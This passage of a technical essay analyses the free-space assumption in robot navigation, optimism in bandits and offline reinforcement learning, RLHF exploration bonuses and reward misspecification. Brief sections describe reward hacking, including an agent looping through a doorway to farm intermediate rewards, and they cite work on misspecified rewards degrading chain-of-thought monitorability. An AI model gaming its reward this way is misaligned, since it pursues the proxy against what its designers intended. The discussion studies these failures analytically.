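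The ratio $\log n/\log\log n$ grows very slowly. *Greedy On-Line Planning* (Koenig, 2002) works out a series of graphs designed to make a related method perform badly. In that method, which has the same lower bound, a robot maps its surroundings by always going to the nearest unvisited place. The robot travels 2.6 times the number of vertices on a graph with 80 vertices, and 4.9 times the number of vertices on a graph with about 31 billion.

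The bounds limit the distance travelled relative to the size of the map, not the length of the shortest path. A robot whose goal is just behind the next wall could travel through most of the building and still stay within them. Mudgal and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that robots move slowly, so a limit on total travel also limits how long the task takes. That limit is a weak guarantee for someone choosing between routes, as in the fork.

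The guarantee also applies only to planning. Its proof depends on the robot remembering each blocked cell and planning around it. A policy trained on the optimistic estimate has no such bound, because the training signal doesn't reward it for going around a blocked door.

### Ordinary terrain

Typical results are much better than the worst case. According to Koenig, a robot that plans with the free-space assumption travels only a small distance when there are few obstacles, as expected, but also when there are many. Stentz (1997), in *Best Information Planning for Unknown, Uncertain, and Changing Domains*, likewise found that planning on the best available information and revising the plan along the way performs well on average compared with competing approaches on certain problems.

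The "best available information" about unknown terrain can be a pessimistic or average estimate as well as an optimistic one. In his 1996 comparison at Carnegie Mellon, Stentz tested all three on random fractal landscapes, where cells can have many different costs rather than being just free or blocked. *Stentz's Algorithm (D\*)*, a reference page on the method, shows an example with a band of high-cost ground in the middle and a way round it further down. An optimistic planner with no map would head straight for the band, while a planner with even a rough map might avoid it.

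Average values worked best across small regions, plausibly because the ground varies less within a small region, so the average is close to the value of any particular cell. Over a large region, the average can hide both a barrier and the way around it. Where the planner had no such averages, the optimistic strategy explored the environment and the pessimistic one refined paths the robot already had.

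The optimistic value is a fallback for when nothing better is known, and its advantage is that the robot sees new ground. That advantage disappears if the estimate becomes a training signal and the robot never drives the route. Stentz was trying to reduce the cost of the robot's actual traverse, so a strategy's wrong guesses counted against it.

### Planners in 2026

The assumption is still in use. *UNSEEN* (2026) describes a navigation system that plans its path to the goal as if unknown space contained no obstacles. The planner also scores positions by what the camera would see from them, favouring views of occupied areas because these are more likely to have the texture and landmarks the robot needs to work out its own position. The score does not include the value of finding out whether the planned path is open.

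In the fork, a wrong guess only makes the path longer. A fast vehicle that guesses wrong may not be able to stop in time, and *FLAP* (2026) warns that optimistic planning can lead to collisions in occupied space. Planners that treat unknown space as occupied are safer, but they can get trapped in dead ends in cluttered surroundings.

Kong and colleagues describe another problem they call navigation deadlock oscillation. A robot heads for a goal in the next room along what looks like the shortest path, but the path runs through a wall. The only door is behind the robot, and the robot doesn't know about it. As the robot approaches the wall, new readings make an earlier waypoint look better, so it turns back. On the way, the waypoint it abandoned looks better again, and the robot keeps going back and forth.

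The free-space assumption can't cause endless oscillation by itself, since a robot that replans with it and has reliable sensors will reach the goal or learn that no route exists. According to Kong and colleagues, one possible additional cause is noisy readings that make blocked areas look passable. The robot may then lose what it had learned about the wall.

The table compares the paper's trained system, CORE Planner, with FAR Planner, a classical method that plans on a graph of mutually visible points. It also includes CORE without its memory, which counts how often the robot has visited each place. Each entry gives the distance travelled in metres and, in brackets, the number of times a person had to free the robot.

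| Environment | FAR Planner | CORE Planner | CORE without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple indoor (simulated) | 19.9 (0) | 19.7 (0) | 20.0 (0) |
| Complex indoor (simulated) | 785.6 (1) | 681.1 (0) | 1,036.1 (5) |
| Forest (simulated) | 285.1 (0) | 272.0 (0) | 386.8 (0) |
| Several rooms (real robot) | 132.2 (3) | 109.1 (0) | not tested |

The classical planner drove only 1 per cent further than CORE in the simple environment and about 5 per cent further in the forest. The larger gaps, 15 and 21 per cent, occurred indoors, where walls hide doors. In the real trial, Kong and colleagues deliberately put the first waypoint behind a nearby wall, so the 21 per cent gap comes from a known trap. The interventions also make the classical planner's indoor distances look better, since without help it might have driven much further or never arrived.

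These gaps can't be attributed to the free-space assumption alone, because CORE also has a trained network and a memory. The last column suggests that the memory matters a great deal. Without it, the trained system drove about a third further than the classical planner in both the complex indoor environment and the forest. Training on simulated trips therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy than planning does, because the policy also needs enough memory of what has happened.

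### A simulator in which unseen ground is free

In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to move among pedestrians without building a virtual city by hand. They cut 33.8 hours of video, filmed by people walking through streets, into 6,075 training episodes of 20 seconds each. For each episode, software estimated the depth of the scene, marked which ground was walkable and tracked the pedestrians. The robot could then move freely through the reconstructed scene while the pedestrians repeated their recorded movements.

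A person with a camera films only part of a street. The simulator needs a default for when the robot leaves that part, and Wang and colleagues chose to treat unfilmed ground as free, in both the map that the policy receives and the map used to check for collisions. The policy therefore can't distinguish unfilmed ground from ground that the camera showed to be clear, and it can't hit a wall that the camera never recorded.

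This closely resembles the case in the derivation where a designer builds training environments from partial maps and leaves the unknown cells empty, but here the map grows as the video plays. Ground that is unobserved at second 5 may turn out to be blocked at second 10, and a robot standing there would then register a collision. Only cells that stay out of view for the whole clip are assumed free throughout.

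Wang and colleagues measured how much the policy uses such cells in 2,155 episodes from cities it had not encountered in training. They calculated the share of the distance over which most of the robot's footprint was on ground the camera never observed.

| Policy | Distance on unobserved ground | Metres per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded walker | 11.2% | 1.7 | – |
| Released policy | 15.2% | 2.3 | 92.6% |
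| Control with shorter training | 14.4% | 2.2 | 91.4% |
| Variant that marks and penalises unobserved cells | 12.7% | 1.8 | 87.4% |

The walker's 11.2 per cent is a useful baseline because the person with the camera walked on that ground, which means it was passable and the free default was correct. It may have gone unobserved because, for example, a camera that points forwards misses the ground right at the walker's feet. The free default is in doubt only for the released policy's extra 4 percentage points, or about 60 centimetres per episode, and some of that ground was probably clear as well.

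The variant in the last row receives a map that marks unobserved cells, and pays a penalty for driving on them. It reduced the share of unobserved ground to 12.7 per cent, from 14.4 per cent for a control with the same amount of training. This removes about half of the excess over the walker. But its success rate was 4 points lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original policy doesn't rely much on unobserved ground, and that penalising all of it can restrict the robot unnecessarily.

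The second conclusion is plausible, given the size of the penalty. The reward includes 0.5 for each metre of progress towards the goal and a deduction of 0.01 for each 0.1-second step. At the released policy's average speed of 1.28 metres per second, a robot heading straight for the goal gains about 0.064 per step from progress. The penalty for having the whole footprint on unobserved ground is 0.05. If it applies at every step, it and the 0.01 deduction cancel almost all of that gain, even on ground that the walker crossed safely. A smaller penalty, or marking the cells without a penalty, might have reduced success less.

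However, the drop in success is hard to interpret, because the simulator that measured it also treats unobserved ground as free. Suppose the control takes a shortcut through a real wall that the camera never recorded, and the simulator counts this as a success. If the variant avoids the shortcut and runs out of time, the simulator counts a failure, although the variant would have done better on the real street. The 4 points correspond to about 86 episodes, and some of those could be cases like this. The comparison can't show whether the variant lost real ability or only successes that depended on treating unobserved ground as free.

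The simulator also makes errors in the other direction. When Wang and colleagues replayed the walkers' own routes with the robot's dimensions, 7 per cent of the episodes ended in a collision with a fixed obstacle, although the person had walked through without difficulty. Differences of a few points in this simulator are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

#### Tests outside the simulator

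Wang and colleagues also tested the policy in Arena, a separate benchmark with pedestrians who react to the robot. Arena provides better evidence because its street scenes are fully modelled, so walls exist whether or not a camera has recorded them. The policy reached the goal in 81.2 per cent of 160 trials, while the best of three competing methods reached it in 75.0 per cent. In a further test, a four-legged robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 8 of 20 for a standard controller from Nav2.

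These results suggest that the free-space default probably did not seriously harm performance. In Arena, 13.8 per cent of trials ended in a collision with a pedestrian, 1.2 per cent in a collision with a wall and 3.8 per cent in a timeout. Even if the default caused every wall collision and timeout, it would account for failures in only 5 per cent of trials. The real robot failed once, when a person approached and its speed limit left it too little time to move aside.

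But neither test included the variant that marks and penalises unobserved cells, so neither shows whether that policy would have done better or worse where the walls are real. Running both versions in Arena would be a fairly simple way to find out.

The tests also offered few opportunities for the mistake in the fork. The real robot travelled 8 to 10 metres past people who moved according to a script, and the Arena goals were 18 to 22 metres away along streets. In these settings, a robot updates its map as it moves and normally sees a wall well before reaching it, so few wall collisions show that the policy avoids walls it can see. Testing whether it would enter a doubtful passage without checking would require a passage that is sometimes closed and a detour long enough to matter.

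The training episodes have the same limitation. Each goal is close to a point that the walker reached, usually about 15 metres ahead, so there is nearly always an open route and the camera has filmed much of it. Looking before committing to a route would rarely help, so a policy could learn to ignore uncertainty and still be close to optimal in these episodes.

### The state of direct evidence

No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on the optimistic estimate and then shown, on complete maps, that it had become naive, so the evidence for this exact mechanism comes from the derivation and related experiments. The derivation is sound for the signal it describes, but it doesn't establish how often designers use such a signal or how close ordinary training gets to the optimum. The Canadian Traveller benchmarks show how much performance a planner loses by acting on the optimistic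 estimate, and the walking-video study shows a modest increase in driving on unobserved ground.

In that study, the released policy used more unobserved ground (15.2 per cent) than the control (14.4 per cent), which had less training. This would be expected if further training brought the policy closer to the naive one. But a difference of 0.8 points between two policies could easily be chance, and the longer training also raised the success rate.

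Direct evidence is lacking, probably in part because many training simulators avoid the problem. Kong and colleagues, for example, trained CORE Planner on complete, computer-generated maps of 100 by 100 metres, with a robot whose sensor reached only 16 metres. The simulator moves the robot through the complete map, so a bad guess about what lies beyond the sensor's range leads to a longer trip and a lower reward. The assumption that unobserved space is free enters the learning signal only when the designer has no complete map, as with a street that someone filmed once while walking through it.

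A direct test could start from complete maps of real buildings. The experimenter would hide the parts that a single recorded trip had not covered, train one policy with the hidden parts treated as free space and another with their real contents, and run both on the complete maps. The experimenter should record the distance each policy travels and how often it looks before committing to a route. If the derivation carries over to ordinary training, the policy trained with free space will look less often, and it will drive further in buildings where passages are often closed and detours are long. In buildings with few closed doors, the two policies might be hard to tell apart.

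## When optimism corrects itself and when it locks in

Many reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to overestimate the value of anything they have not tried, a principle known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. Researchers have proved that it leads to near-optimal behaviour in many problems. The free-space assumption is optimistic in the same way, yet as a training signal it favours the naive policy however long training continues. An exploring agent acts on its optimistic estimate, observes the actual outcome and corrects the estimate. But when a policy is trained on the optimistic estimate itself, it is never penalised for a wrong guess, so nothing corrects the estimate.

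### Optimism as a way to explore

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown average rewards and picks one at each turn. Always playing the machine with the best average so far is risky, because an unlucky start can make the player abandon the best machine for good. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule called UCB1, short for upper confidence bound. After trying each machine once, the player always picks the one with the highest value of

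$$\bar x_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the average reward from machine $i$ so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, $n_i$ is the number of times the player has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of plays.

The second term is a bonus for lack of data. After 1,000 plays in total, it is about 1.18 for a machine with 10 plays and 0.37 for one with 100. A machine can therefore rank first because it pays well or because the player knows little about it. The player gains if the machine pays well, and otherwise moves on as its average falls and its bonus shrinks.

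Auer and colleagues prove that a machine whose average reward is $\Delta$ below the best machine's gets, on average, at most $8\ln n/\Delta^2$ plus about 4 of the first $n$ plays. With average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the worse machine gets at most about 1,030 of 100,000 plays. With 0.55 and 0.45, which are harder to tell apart, the limit is about 9,200. The proof requires each machine's expected reward to stay the same from play to play.

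In a building, an action also changes where the agent is and what it can do next. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) applies optimism to such problems. Its agent starts with a model in which every action earns the maximum possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where the agent keeps earning it. The agent computes the best plan in this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action often enough, it replaces the imagined reward and next state for that action with what it observed.

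The plan either earns nearly as much as the best possible plan or is likely to lead to an action the agent doesn't know well. If the plan uses only actions the agent knows well, its predicted reward is accurate. The estimate for every alternative is at least as high as its real value, so if the plan looks best, no alternative can be much better. If the plan uses a little-known action, the agent learns something, and there is a limited amount to learn. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with high probability, the agent reaches near-optimal reward in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

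The R-max guarantee is very loose in practice. For a problem with 10 states, a planning horizon of 10 steps and a tolerated error of a tenth of the maximum reward, the formula requires about 64 billion tries before an entry counts as known. A robot that plans with D\* works much like the R-max agent. It gives each unknown cell the lowest possible traversal cost, drives, and corrects the map, but with an accurate scanner it needs only one reading of a cell.

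### What self-correction requires

Suppose the robot in the fork makes 100 trips in the same building, with $q=0.5$, and remembers whether the passage is open. Under the naive policy, it travels 10 metres every time if the passage is open. If the passage is blocked, it travels 36 metres on the first trip and 20 on each of the other 99. Its average per trip is

$$\frac{1}{100}\Big[\tfrac12\,(100\cdot 10)+\tfrac12\,(36+99\cdot 20)\Big]=15.08\text{ metres}.$$

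In a new building each time, the memory of earlier passages doesn't help, and the average stays at 23 metres.

| Behaviour on the first visit | Average over 100 trips, same building | Average, new building each time |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the passage (naive) | 15.08 | 23 |
| Look first, then choose | 15.01 | 16 |
| Always take the known route | 20 | 20 |

In a single building, the naive policy is only 7 centimetres per trip worse than looking first. It is almost 5 metres per trip better than always taking the known route, because a robot that assumes the passage is blocked never finds out otherwise. The naive policy overtakes the known route on the second trip, and would do so by the fifteenth even if the passage were open only one time in ten. The optimistic robot travels 16 extra metres once if it guesses wrong, whereas the cautious robot travels 10 extra metres on every trip if the passage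 is open.

Optimism corrects itself like this only if the signal includes what actually happened. The robot stops trying a blocked passage because it has walked into it and the detour lowered its score. If the signal is the optimistic estimate, the naive policy scores 10 whether the passage is open or blocked, so no amount of training reveals the problem.

For optimism to correct itself, the agent must also meet the same unknown again. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a learner that must choose the right first action or end up in a much worse state. Nobody can expect it to guess correctly, and it can learn from a mistake only if it gets back to the start. They therefore consider their results interesting mainly for environments where the agent can reach every state from every other. They also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. A robot that enters a new building each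 day never sees yesterday's passage again, so it can't use what it learned about that passage.

What the robot learned about passages in general can still be useful, provided it can revise its default assumption. Suppose it estimates $q$ as the share of passages it has found open, and starts the count with one imaginary open passage. Its initial estimate is 1, so it follows the naive policy. When it first meets a blocked passage, its estimate almost always drops below $15/16$, the point above which the naive policy is best, and the robot starts to look first. At $q=0.5$, this takes two buildings on average. Compared with looking first from the beginning, the robot loses about 14 metres in total, instead of 7 metres in every building.

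Without the imaginary open passage, a robot whose first passage was blocked would estimate $q$ at zero, take the known route in every later building and never collect another observation. A little optimism keeps the data coming in, but observations must be able to correct it. They can't if the software always marks unknown cells as free, whatever happened in earlier buildings.

### An informative action can still lose out

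Optimism can be wasteful even when it corrects itself. In the single building, the naive robot learns the state of the passage by walking 8 metres into it, although a look would have counted as 1 metre. The loss is small here, but Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) prove in *The End of Optimism?* that it can be arbitrarily large.

They study bandits in which each action is a pair of numbers. Its average reward is the first number times $\theta_1$ plus the second times $\theta_2$, where both $\theta$ values are unknown. In their counterexample, the true values are $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$, and the agent has three actions:

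- $A=(1,0)$ earns 1 on average and is the best.
- $B=(1-\varepsilon,\,8\alpha\varepsilon)$ earns $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how cautious the agent's estimates are.
- $C=(0,1)$ earns nothing on average, but its reward reveals $\theta_2$, and $B$ could beat $A$ only if $\theta_2$ were large enough.

An optimistic agent quickly learns that $C$ can't be the best action and stops choosing it. It then has to tell $A$ and $B$ apart by playing $B$, which takes a number of tries proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Each try loses $\varepsilon$, so the total loss is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. An agent that kept playing $C$ for its information could tell $A$ and $B$ apart with a total loss that doesn't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Both losses grow with the logarithm of the number of plays, so the ratio between them doesn't improve over time.

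Looking first in the fork resembles $C$. Whether the passage is open or blocked, looking first makes the trip 1 metre longer than the best choice for that case. An agent that considers only which action might turn out best will therefore not look first, even though doing so gives the shortest trip on average.

This result applies to very long runs. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that optimistic algorithms are close to optimal in the worst case over all problems of this type. The loss is large only in problems where some action is worth taking purely for the information it provides.

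### Using an optimistic estimate to rule policies out

Paudel and Stein show how to use the free-space assumption in selection without favouring the naive policy. Their robot has several navigation policies and must find the best one for the buildings it works in. Every trip takes place on a new map, so the robot never encounters the same passage twice, but the same policies are available each time. The policies correspond to the slot machines, and the average performance of each is stable enough to learn.

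A standard bandit method would need many expensive trips to rule out a bad policy. To speed this up, the robot uses the replayed costs introduced earlier, with unseen space counted as free. Each time a replayed policy tries to leave the observed area, the program calculates the shortest path to the goal that might exist that way, closes that exit and continues the replay. The lowest total is the policy's lower bound. For trip $k+1$, the robot picks the policy with the lowest value of

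$$\max\!\left(L_k(\pi),\;\; \bar C_k(\pi)-c\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n_k(\pi)}}\right).$$

Here $\bar C_k(\pi)$ is the average realised cost of policy $\pi$ so far, $n_k(\pi)$ is the number of trips the robot has driven with it, and $c$ controls how much the robot explores. The second expression is the usual bandit bound, with the bonus subtracted because these are costs. $L_k(\pi)$ averages the policy's realised costs with its replayed lower bounds.

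Because the rule takes the higher of the two bounds, a replay can make a policy look worse than the bandit bound does, but never better. A low replayed cost only keeps a policy under consideration, and the robot learns the policy's real cost by driving with it. If Paudel and Stein had chosen the policy with the lowest replayed cost, a policy could have been chosen for heading into unseen space near the goal, whatever was there.

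They tested the method in simulated mazes. In the "green" mazes, a green path on a grey floor leads to the goal. The "grey" mazes swap the colours, and in the "random" mazes the green path does not indicate the route to the goal. They trained one policy on 500 mazes of each type and also included their non-learned optimistic planner. The table gives the average cost of using a single policy throughout.

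| Policy | Green mazes | Grey mazes | Random mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic planner | 206 | 194 | 177 |
| Trained on green | 150 | 483 | 558 |
| Trained on grey | 619 | 154 | 419 |
| Trained on random | 232 | 238 | 180 |

In the green mazes, the optimistic planner's cost is 37 per cent higher than that of the best learned policy, but the worst learned policy's cost is three times the planner's. A policy that has learned the wrong colour follows it in the wrong direction, while the planner ignores colour. In the random mazes, the optimistic planner is the best of the four. The free-space assumption is therefore a reasonable fallback when nobody knows whether the training environment resembles the real one.

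Paudel and Stein ran 200 series of 100 trips in each environment and measured cumulative regret, the total shortfall relative to always using the best single policy. They report that in the mazes, replay that treated unseen space as blocked reduced regret by 84 to 88 per cent compared with the standard bandit. That assumption suits these mazes because they have no loops. The default, which treats unseen space as free and doesn't require knowing this, reduced regret by 72 to 75 per cent.

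| Environment | Fall in regret, unseen space free | Fall in regret, unseen space blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Green mazes | 75% | 88% |
| Grey mazes | 72% | 85% |
| Random mazes | 74% | 84% |
| Offices, first colour scheme | 14% | 96% |
| Offices, second colour scheme | 12% | 66% |

The offices have connected hallways, so an unseen door could lead to a shortcut. The free default then gives almost every policy a low bound, so the replay rules out very few. An optimistic estimate used safely rarely excludes a good policy, but it may exclude hardly any policies at all.

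The blocked default did much better in the offices, but it can wrongly exclude a good policy, which is then rarely tried, leaving few chances to measure its real cost. This may have happened in the second office type. Over the first 40 trips, the average cost was 458 with the blocked default and 508 with the free one. The published averages imply that the blocked default barely improved over the remaining 60 trips, averaging about 452 to the free default's 454, although the best policy costs only 425.

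### Lock-in on fixed data

Live trials are often slow or dangerous, so many designers use offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner trains on recorded actions and outcomes and can't collect more. It still has to estimate the value of actions that nobody took, by extrapolating from the recorded ones. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) analyses the resulting extrapolation error, which comes from a mismatch between the actions in the data and those the current policy would choose. Rarely recorded actions can also cause it, because training gives them little weight.

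Suppose a company has records of 1,000 trips through the fork, all by the known route. A network trained on them estimates 20 metres for the known route. Its estimate for the passage, say 10 metres, is a guess not based on any data. The policy with the shortest estimated distance enters the passage, although the true distance that way is 23 metres at $q=0.5$. The flaw is locked in, because none of the records contains a trip through the passage and further training on them can't correct the guess.

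If the network had guessed 30 metres instead, the policy would have taken the known route, and the wrong guess would have done no further harm. Only overly favourable guesses send the policy somewhere new, and when there are many untried actions, at least one is likely to look far too good.

The error also spreads to earlier decisions. In Q-learning, a common method, the network learns to match the target

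$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the current step, $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards, and $Q(s',a')$ is the network's own estimate for action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. With costs, the maximum becomes a minimum. Imagine a room 5 metres before the fork, with another route to the goal that costs 18 metres. The estimate for going to the fork is $5+10=15$ metres, so the robot chooses it, although the true cost is $5+23=28$. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the maximisation picks out the favourable error, and using one estimate to train another passes it backwards.

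Neural networks can make overestimation worse. When training raises the estimated value of one action, it can also raise the values of similar actions, including the overrated one that produced the increase. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) calls this a vicious loop and notes that it gets worse when data are scarce. An agent learning live would try the overrated action and correct the estimate, but *Keep Doing What Worked* (2020) says that "correction never occurs" when the data set is fixed.

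Marking the unknown cells in a set of partial maps as free creates the same trap more reliably. A network may overestimate or underestimate the value of an untried action, but the free-space assumption can only err toward optimism. In the walking-video simulator of Wang and colleagues, this trap occurs on ground that stays out of view throughout a clip.

More data helps only if it covers the right actions. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results on how many samples a learner needs, and separates the coverage of the data from the complexity of the problem. A live learner creates its own coverage by exploring, while an offline learner has only the existing records. The usual measure of coverage is, roughly, how much more often a situation occurs under the policy of interest than in the data. If one recorded trip in 100 enters the passage, the figure for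 the naive policy is about 100, and the number of samples needed rises with it. If no recorded trip enters the passage, the figure is infinite, and no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions. Designers can add a pessimistic assumption about untried actions, which prevents the robot from pursuing them but gives it no information about their actual consequences.

### Exploration bonuses that do not explore

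Developers of language models have tried to add optimism on purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes pairs of responses, people mark the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to raise the predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. In the online version, it writes new responses, gets new judgements and repeats. The new judgements update the reward model, so an overrated response can lose its high score, but only if the language model writes it. A response that the reference model almost never produces may never be judged.

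An exploratory bonus is meant to fix this by raising the predicted reward of rarely tried responses. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that the standard theoretical form of the bonus doesn't do so. This form favors reward models under which the best policy could earn more, after subtracting the drift penalty. With the usual penalty, KL divergence, training with this bonus leads to the same policies as training without it.

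We can see why by adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt. This raises the bonus but doesn't change the predicted choice between any two responses or the best policy. With several other penalties, the bonus does change the policy, but it favours responses that the reference model already writes often, which is the opposite of what optimism requires.

The experiments agree with the proof. With the KL penalty, the unmodified bonus did not change how often the trained model beat its base model, which was 78.42 per cent of the time for a Mistral model and 73.11 per cent for a Llama model. With a penalty based on the Hellinger distance, the bonus lowered these rates by about 1 and 3 points, respectively. Several earlier systems benefited from their bonuses, but Li and colleagues attribute this to approximations in the code that differ from the stated theory.

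Their corrected bonus gives more weight to responses the reference model rarely writes. With the KL penalty, it raised the win rates by a modest 1 to 3 points. It helped more on mathematics after Li and colleagues removed training problems that the reference model could already solve within two attempts. Across three test sets, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 56.9 per cent to between 61.9 and 62.8 per cent. Optimism should help most here, since the model seldom finds correct answers to the remaining problems unaided.

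### From fixed data to live learning

Lock-in on fixed data can end when the agent starts to act, but performance may suffer first. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) describes a severe early drop in performance as the usual result of moving an agent from recorded data to live learning. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) describes the same difficulty in robots, where a deployed policy reaches situations that the data barely cover and its value estimates are unreliable. Part of the early drop probably comes from the agent trying overrated actions for the first time.

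How optimistic an agent should be when it starts learning live depends on how closely the live task matches the records it trained on. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a range of policies on the same records. The most optimistic policies maximise the return that a learned model of the environment predicts, and the most pessimistic ones stay where that model is least uncertain. In the motivating experiment, a pessimistic policy did best when the live task matched the records, but an optimistic one did best when the task had new dynamics and rewards. The same reversal appeared in four other settings.

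The paper's system, HiP3, therefore keeps several policies and lets a bandit algorithm choose among them at every step of live learning, based on the rewards it actually receives. The tests covered 12 pairings of a simulated walking or hopping robot with a data set, with 100,000 live steps each. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert level, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on altered ones. Cal-QL, which also starts from recorded data but keeps a single policy, averaged 65.7 and 44.3.

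MBPO, which learned from scratch with no records, averaged 71.9 and 59.4, more than Cal-QL in both cases. An agent that starts from records can therefore do worse than one that starts from nothing, although part of the gap may be because MBPO also learns a model of the environment and Cal-QL doesn't.

Keeping several policies seems to matter in its own right, since a version of HiP3 with only one policy scored lower in all 12 altered tasks. On average, the bandit gave the policy it used most only 42 per cent of the steps, so it didn't settle on one. HiP3 also benefited from trying its policies on the live task before the 100,000 steps began and keeping the most promising ones. When the researchers ranked the policies from records instead, the average score on four altered tasks fell from 82.1 to 78.4. Performance still dips at the start of live learning, which is tolerable in a simulator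 but may not be in a robot that can damage itself or its surroundings.

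## Reward misspecification: what the signal leaves out counts as harmless

In the fork example, the designer is right to reward shorter trips, and the signal goes wrong only because it makes too favourable an assumption about an unseen passage. A designer can also reward the wrong thing, or forget to score something that matters, and then even a robot with a complete map learns the wrong behaviour.

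A learning signal is misspecified if it ranks some policies differently from the true goal. If $S$ is the signal and $C$ is the true cost, counting everything the designer cares about, then there are two policies with

$$S(\pi_1)<S(\pi_2)\quad\text{but}\quad C(\pi_1)>C(\pi_2).$$

Skalse and colleagues based their 2022 definition of a hackable proxy on the same kind of reversal. Inaccuracy alone doesn't cause a reversal, since an equal error for every policy leaves their order unchanged. The optimistic estimate is misspecified because, in the fork at $q=0.5$, it ranks the naive policy ahead of looking first, even though looking first has the lower true cost.

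*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) applies a different test to single outputs of a language model. It counts an output as reward hacking if the output's misspecified reward is higher than its true reward. When the passage is blocked, this test would flag both the naive policy and looking first, because the optimistic signal overstates the reward for both. The test detects the overstatement, but not whether it changes which policy scores highest.

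### A wrong goal, a missing term and a wrong guess

A signal sets the wrong goal if it rewards something the designer doesn't want for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards for intermediate targets, which designers often add to guide training. In its main example, the agent loops endlessly at an intermediate target. Even a small reward can cause this. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching its goal, which ends the trip, and 0.01 each time it passes through a doorway. If trips have no time limit, a robot that goes back and forth through one doorway several hundred times earns more than one that reaches the goal.

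A reward has a missing term when it leaves out something the designer cares about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, on dirt paths rather than lawns where possible. Her reward covers dirt, grass and the target, but not lava, because she didn't expect any. A robot that meets lava may therefore drive straight into it.

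In the fork example, the error is a wrong guess about facts. The signal measures the right quantity and includes every term, but it computes the trip length as if the passage were open, which it may not be.

A complete map fixes the wrong guess but not the other two errors. Once the signal uses the real state of the passage, its average over many buildings is the true cost, and the ranking is right. A map that marks every lava cell doesn't help the engineer, because her reward still has no term for lava.

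*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes finite training data as a second source of misspecification, because the data specify the objective on only part of the input space. If a designer trains a network to predict rewards from pictures of dirt and grass, the network will also output a reward for a picture of lava. That number is a guess, because the training data contain no information about how the designer values lava.

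### A zero weight works like a free cell

Suppose the cost of a path is its length plus a penalty for each kind of hazard on it:

$$\text{cost}=\text{length}+\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k.$$

Here $\phi_k$ is how much of hazard $k$ the path meets, and $w_k$ is how bad each unit of it is. For the passage in the fork, the length is 10 metres, $w$ is 26 metres, and $\phi$ is 1 if the passage is blocked and 0 if it is open. The free-space assumption sets $\phi$ to 0. With lava, the robot may know exactly how many cells it will cross, but the reward sets $w$ to 0. In both cases the product is zero, so the path gets the same score as if the hazard didn't exist.

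The derivation for the naive policy therefore also applies here. If the reward has no term for lava, the shortest path scores best even when it crosses lava.

Treating an unknown cell as free can never make a path look worse than it is, but giving an omitted feature zero weight is favourable only if the feature is harmful. A robot whose reward has no term for gold will walk past it. How favourable zero is also depends on the rest of the reward. In one experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. On that scale, a robot that scored lava at zero would choose it over grass but not over dirt.

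### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The engineer tested her reward on maps without lava. On those maps, a reward that penalises lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so writing a reward that ignores lava doesn't show that she meant the robot to ignore it. The robot assumes only that the reward she wrote leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind.

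If $\tilde w$ are the written weights and $w$ are candidates for the true ones, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

The vector $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each terrain the robot meets, on average, when it follows the written reward in the training environment. $\beta$ is how good the robot assumes the engineer is at writing rewards, and $Z(w)$ normalizes over all the rewards she could have written. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the lava weight drops out of the exponent. It also drops out of $Z(w)$, because no reward could have led the robot to lava on that map. If the prior $P(w)$ treats the weights as independent, the robot's posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior.

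This uncertainty is useful only if the planner takes it into account. A robot that maximises expected reward plans with the average weight. If its prior for lava is symmetric around zero, the average is zero and it drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample a set of weights from the distribution and choose the path that does best under the worst of them:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s\in\xi}\min_{i}\,w_i\cdot\phi(s).$$

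This version picks the worst set of weights separately at each step $s$ of the path $\xi$. Picking one worst set for the whole path was substantially less reliable. They suspect this is because a single set then has to give the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

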